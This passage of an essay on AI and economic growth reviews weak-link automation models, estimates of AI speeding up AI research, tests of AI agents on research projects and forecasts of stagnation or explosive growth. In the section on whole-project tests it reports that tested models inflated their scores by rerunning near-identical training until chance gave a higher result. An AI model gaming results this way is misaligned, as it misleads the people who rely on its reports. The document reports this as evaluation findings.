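output after / output before = (1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε))

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of GDP | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
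| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

If ε is one half, infinite software would make the country only 2 percent richer, which is software's share of GDP. If ε is 1 or more, there are no weak links, and infinite productivity at any one task would make output infinite.

The result for cognitive work is more sensitive to assumptions than the result for software. The formula leaves the displaced office workers idle. With ε at 0.3, output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19 percent if they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, even without more machines.

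Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Most studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower.

### How much machines and people have improved

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a machine or a person can do any task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Each has its own productivity at each task. A firm automates a task when the machine's cost falls to the cost of a worker doing the same job. At that moment the switch saves nothing, because the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than a person would have:

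TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machine advantage

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus productivity growth from any other source. The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

To separate the two, the model uses another effect of automation. When machines take over some tasks, the same number of workers can concentrate on the rest. If x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, then:

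growth of labour productivity = baseline + x/(1 − ε)

Labour productivity here means output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income. In American private business it grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and x averaged 1.7 percent. With ε at 0.3, automation contributed about 2.4 points, which leaves a baseline of −0.1. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital received 35 percent of income, so the machine advantage was about 3.6 points a year. On these figures, people barely improved at their tasks while machines improved quickly. The official data already subtract the effect of more schooling, which makes the result for people less surprising. Without a computer, a graduate today would probably be little better at inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950.

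The second equation is exact only if newly automated tasks use as much labour as the average task that people still do. Jones and Tonetti assume that they use at least as much, so −0.1 is an upper limit on the baseline and 3.6 is a lower limit on the machine advantage. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at work people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects. Firms would then automate first where human labour is expensive. The argument is plausible, but they have not tested it.

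### Asking ChatGPT when machines took over

There are no official statistics on when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them, to estimate this. They had it list 100 or more tasks that were essential to an industry throughout the period and that people could do in principle. They then asked it what fraction of each task machines had done in various years, and averaged the answers. For private business as a whole, the estimated share done by machines rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

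They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency. The results depend heavily on it. If the true automation rate is half ChatGPT's estimate, the lower limit on the machine advantage drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could account for almost all TFP growth.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become very cheap, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvements would have affected a shrinking part of the economy. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent.

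The 87 percent figure is uncertain, partly because it depends on ε. With ε at 0.1 the loss is 57 percent, and with ε at 0.5 it is 134 percent, which means TFP would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk about the paper, put automation's contribution at around half. The 87 percent calculation also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if firms could not have given them new tasks. Inventors might well have turned to other problems, such as making workers more productive.

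Even a figure of half would weaken the historical objection, because it would mean that automation has raised growth all along. Growth would have stayed steady because machines took over a fairly steady share of the remaining human tasks each year, around 2 percent. AI would then raise growth if it increased that share.

### Two simulations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with β = 3 and λ = 1, and assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year. In their model, research uses the same mix of machines and labour as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds up research as well as production. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. One simulation extends the past trends in private business, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

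| | History continues | Whole economy resembles the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machine advantage | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060 |

In both simulations, growth rises this century rather than stagnating, even with a β of 3. The second simulation eventually reaches infinite income unless people must always do some essential tasks, but weak links delay infinite income by decades.

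The simulation's dates already look too early. It starts with output per hour growing by 4.2 percent a year, but American output per hour has grown by only about 2 percent a year since 2019.

The slow acceleration in the first simulation also depends on some favourable assumptions. The model begins with a drag on TFP of 0.6 points a year from other causes, such as worse allocation of workers and capital, and lets it fade away, which raises growth without any help from AI. Population growth matters even more. In this simulation, 1 percent more research eventually raises income per person by 0.95 percent, far more than the third of a percent in Jones's national accounting, because new ideas also let machines take over more tasks. Calling this number Φ (phi), long-run growth is:

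growth = Φn/(1 − Φ)

In the simulation that continues historical trends, growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year if the world's population grew 1 percent a year, but only after a very long transition. If the population stopped growing, economic growth would eventually fall to zero, so this simulation postpones stagnation but does not rule it out. In the simulation based on computers, Φ is about 2, and growth accelerates without limit even with a constant population.

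Jones and Tonetti also consider a variant in which 3 percent of tasks can never be automated. If past trends continue, this makes no visible difference for about 75 years. Eventually growth falls to a low rate that depends on how fast people improve at the remaining tasks. That improvement starts at 0.5 percent a year, but because it also comes from new ideas, their equations imply that it would slow to 0.2 percent a year with population growth of 1 percent and to zero with a constant population. A few permanent weak links could therefore bring back the stagnation that semi-endogenous theory predicts, though at much higher incomes than today's.

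### Bottlenecks within research

Benjamin Jones, who proposed the idea of the burden of knowledge, applies similar reasoning to research itself in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He asks how much more progress a laboratory could make with the same budget if machines improved. The answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He sets ε at one half for most of his examples.

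About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do in research, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. The equation for the whole economy gives only 1.5 times for the same share and the same ε. The research figure is higher because a laboratory can spend the money it saves on hiring more people, which a whole country cannot do. But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments such as telescopes, which better software does not replace. If AI could do only half of the tasks in that third, even infinite intelligence would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

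Much larger gains are possible once machines take over work people now do. The table assumes machines are infinitely productive at all the tasks they do.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Speed of progress (now = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold acceleration therefore requires machines to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do now, however intelligent the machines are. Once they take over 80 percent, they need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines. This is why Benjamin Jones expects the range of tasks AI can do to matter more than how well it does some of them. He thinks AI could speed up mathematics and software design enormously, because these fields consist almost entirely of thinking, but might speed up drug development much less, because it requires many experiments.

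His value for ε comes from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. It compared teams of scientists and inventors in hundreds of fields and found that, in the typical field, the weaker members affected the results more than the stronger ones did. This shows that researchers cannot easily make up for each other's weaknesses. The study is only indirect evidence about machines, which might check or redo weak work more easily than a colleague could.

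*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about AI research. Efficiency is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The paper's model implies that the slower of the two sets the pace of AI progress. Standard models, which count only the total quantity of research labour, imply that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, and the paper calls this implausible. By the same reasoning, running more copies of an AI system does not help with tasks the system cannot do.

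These multiples describe the immediate effect on the speed of progress, which fades if β is above zero and research effort stops rising. Economic growth also faces what Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow-moving fields hold back the whole economy. A tenfold increase in growth would require AI to overcome the bottlenecks in most fields. Much smaller gains would still matter. If AI raised TFP growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would be about 50 times today's level after 150 years.

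### Estimates for the next ten years

Economists also disagree about how much AI will add to growth in the near future. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates from 2024. Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points.

An extra 0.1 points would be hard to detect on top of the slow TFP growth of 2005 to 2015, while an extra 0.7 points would bring growth back to about its rate during the internet boom. Both figures are far below explosive growth, but neither implies stagnation, because they are additions to whatever growth would have happened anyway. They date from 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now, so they may be out of date, especially the lower one.

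*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, accepts that AI will keep improving rapidly. The editor still expects only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, because AI does not create land or natural resources, and organisations and governments take time to change. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a famous 2005 race for them.

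### Whether the past rate of automation still applies

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links exist, but doubt that past data show how long they will last. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the model a reasonable account of past growth but doubts that its parameters will stay the same, because AI might raise λ and lower β.

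Coey also objects that, in the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies will aim their research at the tasks that hold them back most. This is a fair criticism, but companies have always had that incentive, so the historical rate of automation already reflects it. The objection is stronger if the incentive grows. When machines do nearly all tasks cheaply, the few left to people take a rising share of income, so a machine that could do them would be worth a great deal.

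His proposal to add digital workers as a third input, alongside people and ordinary machines, would change the results only if digital workers could do tasks that only people can do in the model. The model already leads to explosive growth if machines eventually do every task.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Growth reaches 13 percent by then in a more recent version of Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. The blogger thinks that how easily one task can substitute for another hardly matters once people are no longer the weak links, though energy and other physical limits would still restrain growth.

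Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find more generally that automation can overcome bottlenecks if it spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's second equation gives an idea of how fast that is. If capital's share of income stays constant and the baseline is zero, income per person grows at a rate of x/(1 − ε), where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With ε at 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires x to be about 21 percent, which would halve the number of human tasks about every three years. The historical rate was 1.7 percent, which halves the number about every 40 years. Severe bottlenecks therefore do not put a ceiling on growth, but explosive growth would need automation about twelve times as fast as in the past.

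Bayesian Investor cites the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete as evidence that automation is speeding up. This is good evidence for computer work, but much weaker evidence for caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old house, two of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades. The blogger argues that robots now mainly lack training data and ordinary engineering, but offers little evidence that robots will be ready by 2030.

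Productivity data do not show faster automation so far. By the same equation, the 2.1 percent rise in American output per hour in the year to the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to an automation rate of about 1.5 percent, close to the historical rate. The calculation is crude, and firms may need years to reorganise around AI. It also cannot show whether the historical rate will hold once machines can do most of the remaining tasks.

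Weak links may also make AI dangerous sooner. Jones points out that harming a single essential link can do great damage, so someone who used a powerful AI system to attack banks or a virology laboratory could cause great harm long before AI had automated enough tasks to raise growth much.

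## Measurements of how far AI speeds up research

Faster research would show up in national productivity figures only after firms had widely adopted the results. It might show up earlier inside AI companies, which already use their models to help design new ones. Economists who study these companies want to know whether better AI adds to research effort faster than further improvements get harder to find.

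The idea production function turns this into a condition. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when engineers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in A increases research effort by θ (theta) percent, because better models do more of the work. If the numbers of people and chips stay the same, research effort is proportional to A^θ, and the equation becomes:

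growth of A ∝ A^(λθ − β)

Progress speeds up as A rises if λθ is greater than β, which is the same as:

(λ/β) × θ > 1

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If research effort grows by 1 percent a year, efficiency eventually grows by λ/β percent a year. For technology in the American economy as a whole, the ratio is about one third.

### The loop from better algorithms to better models

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) divide θ into two steps. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models make research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without a company hiring more people or buying more chips.

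The estimates for the loop measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency in language models has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing power that leading companies use for research. Because efficiency and these research inputs have grown at about the same rate, λ/β is about 1. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points.

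With λ/β at 1, a company whose algorithms have become three times as efficient needs three times the research effort to maintain its rate of progress. Those 7 points must therefore triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

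The observed productivity gain is about 9 percent per point, compounded. When Anthropic released its coding tool in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI clearly made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Anthropic's model of that time, and the company's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. On these figures, AI speeds up AI research, but the feedback loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

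### Weaknesses in the two figures

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it rests on engineers' own judgement. The figure also comes from the launch document of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4 percent per point.

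Engineers are also only one input to research. According to a 2024 estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model, and most of the rest went on computing. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making staff four times as productive raises that effort by only 59 percent (4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59), or about 3 percent per point.

The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved and research effort has grown. Estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate of sixfold. The table shows the threshold recalculated for each rate, and the last column illustrates what would follow if research effort had also grown faster.

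| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold if research effort triples each year | Threshold if research effort grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 30% |
| 3-fold | 15% | 25% |
| 6-fold | 9% | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 12% |

A gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough at the highest rate of algorithmic progress in the middle column. But research effort has probably grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research budgets, so outsiders cannot tell which cell of the table applies.

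### Signs that the effect is growing

An average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last 4 doubled it again, the gain per point would rise from about 6 percent to 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect a rising trend because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by Claude and human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

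The paper calls for randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That would pass the 15 percent threshold if the two models were less than about four points apart on the index. But the trial covered a single task with an obvious measure of success, and it counted only hours of human work, not the cost of computing.

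METR also had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The 59 percent gain calculated above falls within this range, but a fourfold gain does not. Outsiders cannot check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A doubling of speed is also compatible with a loop below the threshold, which speeds up progress for a time but does not keep accelerating it.

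The measurements may get worse as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### Returns to research on software

If machines did all AI research, and each gain in efficiency simply let a company run more of them, θ would be 1. Progress would then keep accelerating only if λ/β were above 1. Economists have estimated this ratio for several kinds of software by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research.

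| Kind of software | λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Automated problem solvers | 3.5 | – |

The figures for chess, linear programming (a method for making the best use of limited resources) and problem solvers come from the 2024 survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the other two in 2025. All five figures are far above the ratio for the American economy. But the ranges for chess and image recognition include 1, and growing computing power probably accounts for part of the gains.

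Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to allow for this in a 2025 review. Their estimates for software initially ranged from 1 to 4, but fell to 0.5 to 2 after they accounted for limited computing power for experiments, according to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). The evidence therefore leaves open whether fully automated software research would speed up or fade out.

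### Whether AI research needs more chips

Most of the computing power that AI companies use for research goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Adding many AI researchers would speed up progress even with the same chips if researchers can make up for fewer experiments by choosing them better, but if every idea needs a large experiment, the extra researchers would spend their time waiting for chips.

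The effect of adding researchers depends heavily on how easily they can substitute for experiments. If a company gets ten times as many researchers but no more computing power for experiments, and the two are equally important and substitute for each other moderately well (an elasticity of 1), research effort rises about threefold. If research needs them in fixed proportions, research effort does not rise at all.

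In a 2025 paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily staff and computing can substitute for each other in AI research. They examined how AI companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. Their results range from fixed proportions to easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as models do. A company could measure substitution directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

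Better algorithms may also be worth little without larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about 2.6-fold of that gain was independent of the size of the training run. If companies stopped enlarging their runs, most of the progress might stop too. However, researchers have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected bigger computers every year. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit it.

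The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capabilities can approach infinity at a finite date only if each round of the loop keeps getting shorter. If the first generation of models took a year to produce and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. If training and testing a model always took at least three months, capabilities would stay finite at every date, however large each improvement was, though progress could still be faster than exponential.

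### Efficiency and capability measured separately

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the slower of two kinds of progress, in efficiency and in capability, sets the pace. It estimates the return to research for each, and both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). When Tadepalli drew each input at random from its plausible range, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases, but he warns against treating that share as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

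Efficiency looks like the more likely bottleneck, but this depends on an optimistic measure of capability. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. At that rate, AI would take over 92 percent of the work people do now within a year and more than 99 percent within two. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. The measure is optimistic because the test tasks are probably much easier to automate than the rest of a researcher's job.

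The estimate for efficiency is also uncertain because the four measures of efficiency growth that Tadepalli combines range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. With the slowest, the return to research would be about 0.1 and progress would soon fade. Knowing the true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome in his model. The model also leaves out experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

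### Tests on whole research projects

Two tests in 2026 gave AI models complete research problems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's test, in which the models had to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. Each tested model had 3,000 hours on graphics chips. Human researchers had recently published a good method, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but the tested models had never seen it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve the language model at all.

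Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their working notes described this as misleading. Anyone who used such a model for research would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time saved. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, scored higher but still did not match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

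Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an AI agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The agent, which ran on Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

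The agent's judgement was much weaker than its engineering. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, and finished with more than half of its budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agent responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

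These tests cover only three research questions, and the graders in the second knew that a machine had written the papers. They are still better evidence about full automation than benchmarks with a fixed score, because the task includes choosing what to try and when to give up. The results are also consistent with the engineers' reports of large gains, because a model that writes all the code can save a research team a lot of time even if people have to supply the judgement. Later models have not closed the gap in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

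### Major results in mathematics

AI has produced much more impressive results in mathematics. In November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, open since 1859. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of AI discoveries, quotes an account of Anthropic's work on the problem, in which a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model.

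Other results came in quick succession. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic problem in logic takes exponentially long to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer checked OpenAI's proof and that researchers posted simpler ones within days. Genewein and colleagues also list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and a mathematician working with Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. These results show that AI can produce major ideas, though as recently as April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he knew of no new discovery by a language model.

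AI has done better in mathematics than in open-ended research, probably because mathematical answers are easier to check. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, so a model can try thousands of approaches and quickly discard the bad ones. Testing a new training method requires an expensive experiment, and chance affects the result.

*Q* looks for a change in the overall rate of discovery, which great results alone do not measure. Its data run up to August 2026, before the largest mathematical results. The change is clearest in computer security. People reported 36 vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in less than half of 2026, compared with 9 in all of 2025. The number of new combinatorics papers doubled between January and July, though paper counts are a poor measure of progress.

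The survey finds no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. One is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants and earlier researchers have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that reduction. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that a single human invention in 2024, the training method Muon, cut the time by 21 percent.

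This is evidence against a general acceleration of research by mid-2026, but it is incomplete. AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Security researchers may also have spent far more on AI than people working on other problems. If so, discovery elsewhere could speed up once budgets there rise.

### How soon a discovery raises output

A proof raises output only if it leads to something people can use. Mathematicians had already worked out many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it was true, so the proof makes those results certain but doesn't add a new product. A faster algorithm on paper may not help much either, because theorists measure its speed on ever larger problems, and the advantage may appear only at sizes nobody needs. A proof can still matter economically decades later if engineers build on its methods.

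Practical algorithms can raise output within days because a company can copy new code to all its computers at almost no cost. The gain depends on how much of the work the algorithm affects. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better programs, made one calculation used to train the company's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened total training time by 1 percent.

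Drugs take the longest to develop. Suppose researchers need four years to find a promising molecule and seven more to test it on patients and win approval. If AI found the molecule instantly, development would still take seven years. AI could also suggest many more candidates, but hospitals and patients can take part in only a limited number of trials. Better predictions of which drugs will work might help more than additional candidates, because most candidates fail during testing.

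Because of these delays, most of AI's recent discoveries could not have raised output yet, so the modest productivity growth in 2026 is weak evidence that they are unimportant.

### Faster AI research and faster research in general

A self-sustaining acceleration of research at AI companies might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce goods and services. The acceleration can continue even if only narrow capabilities improve. AI companies could therefore keep training AI systems to program better while progress in nursing, construction or biology stayed slow, perhaps because little data exists on how people do such work.

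They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably be concentrated in software, mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to check. Narrow progress could still become broad if, for instance, an AI system discovered how to learn a new job from very few examples. So far the economic effects look small. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

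A small gain in research productivity across all fields could matter more for stagnation than a large gain in AI research alone. In Jones's accounting, ideas add 1 percent a year to income because research effort grows by 3 percent a year. If the number of human researchers stopped growing, AI could maintain that contribution by making research 3 percent more productive every year, without self-sustaining acceleration. Research in medicine, energy and manufacturing, as well as in software, would have to be 4.4 times as productive after 50 years as it is now.

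## What economists, forecasters and philosophers expect

Expert expectations are weak evidence, because nobody has a record of forecasting growth eighty years ahead and most experts draw on the same history and the same few models. They still add some information, because a person can weigh politics, adoption and unknown causes together and put a probability on the result, which growth models rarely do.

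A 2018 survey by Christensen, the most systematic that Davidson found for his 2021 study, asked experts nominated by their peers how fast world output per person would grow on average until 2100. Their combined answer was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Assuming a normal distribution, that implies about a 4 percent chance of average growth below 0.1 percent and practically no chance of 30 percent. But the experts saw growth data only for 1900 to 2000, and rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. World output per person could also keep rising after the frontier had stagnated, because poor countries would still be catching up.

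### Davidson's probabilities in 2021

Davidson gave his own probabilities for growth in world output per person during the rest of the century. He rounded them, so they add up to slightly more than 100 percent.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | 30% |
| No explosive growth, but above 5% a year for more than 20 years | 8% |
| Average growth of 1.5% to 5% | 25% |
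| Average growth below 1.5% | 40% |

The last row roughly corresponds to frontier income per person growing by less than 1 percent a year, and most of that range is a slowdown.

He started from a 45 percent chance that by 2080 AI could do any job a person can do remotely. If so, he thought it 80 percent likely that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and 75 percent likely that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying the three gives 27 percent, and a small allowance for other causes brings the total close to 30 percent. Without such AI, he put the chance of slow growth at 65 percent, mainly because he trusts semi-endogenous theory.

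In hindsight, the most important number in Davidson's forecast is the 45 percent probability of such AI by 2080. Someone who now puts that probability at 90 percent and keeps his other estimates would give explosive growth a probability of about 54 percent and slow growth about 18 percent. Davidson expected slow growth largely because he expected AI to take a long time. He also warned that on a different day he might have put the probability of explosive growth anywhere from 15 to 60 percent. Ordinary growth since 2021 is not evidence against his forecast, because he did not expect explosive growth within 20 years.

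### MacAskill on a long stagnation

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), Will MacAskill considered stagnation the most likely of four paths for this century, giving it a 35 percent chance, compared with 30 percent for faster-than-exponential growth. *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a critical review, quotes these figures from an endnote. According to the reviewer, MacAskill counts any slowdown in GDP growth not caused by a global catastrophe as stagnation, so his 35 percent covers more than near-zero growth.

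His main reason is that new ideas get harder to find, as semi-endogenous theory holds. Research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, by his estimate, while productivity growth has stayed the same or fallen slightly. For example, Einstein transformed physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, whereas the Large Hadron Collider cost about $5 billion and needed thousands of people.

MacAskill gives several reasons why stagnation might last a very long time, even though a single country could end it by restarting technological progress. The world's cultures are becoming more alike, and a shared culture or a world government might be hostile to new technology. A shrinking population would contain fewer people who could restart progress, and repeated catastrophes could interrupt every attempt. If stagnation has a 90 percent chance of lasting two centuries and a 10 percent chance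 of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length is 1,180 years.

MacAskill worries about the length because the risk of a catastrophe that destroys civilisation builds up over time. But using the expected length exaggerates this danger. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 0.1 percent a year. A stagnation of exactly 1,180 years would carry a total risk of 69 percent. With MacAskill's mixture of lengths, the total is only 26 percent, because the ten-thousand-year case has only a one in ten chance of happening and the risk in that case cannot exceed 100 percent.

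The reviewer puts the probability of stagnation this century at 5 percent. The combined forecast of five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, is also 5 percent, but the reviewer is one of the five. Their individual answers ranged from 1 to 10 percent. The reviewer gives "transformative" AI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100, which leaves at most 20 percent for stagnation. The reviewer also thinks that even without AI, some countries would turn to human cloning or genetic enhancement, and that official statistics may miss a large increase in research output. The argument about statistics is the weakest, because the errors economists have found are much too small to hide such an increase.

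Most of the gap between MacAskill's 35 percent chance of stagnation and the reviewer's 5 percent comes from AI timing. The reviewer estimates that MacAskill gives transformative AI about a 33 percent chance of arriving, and stagnation about a 52 percent chance if it does not, compared with the reviewer's own 25 percent in that case. MacAskill's 35 percent would fall to about 10 if he adopted only the reviewer's view of AI, and to about 17 if he adopted only the reviewer's view of a world without transformative AI.

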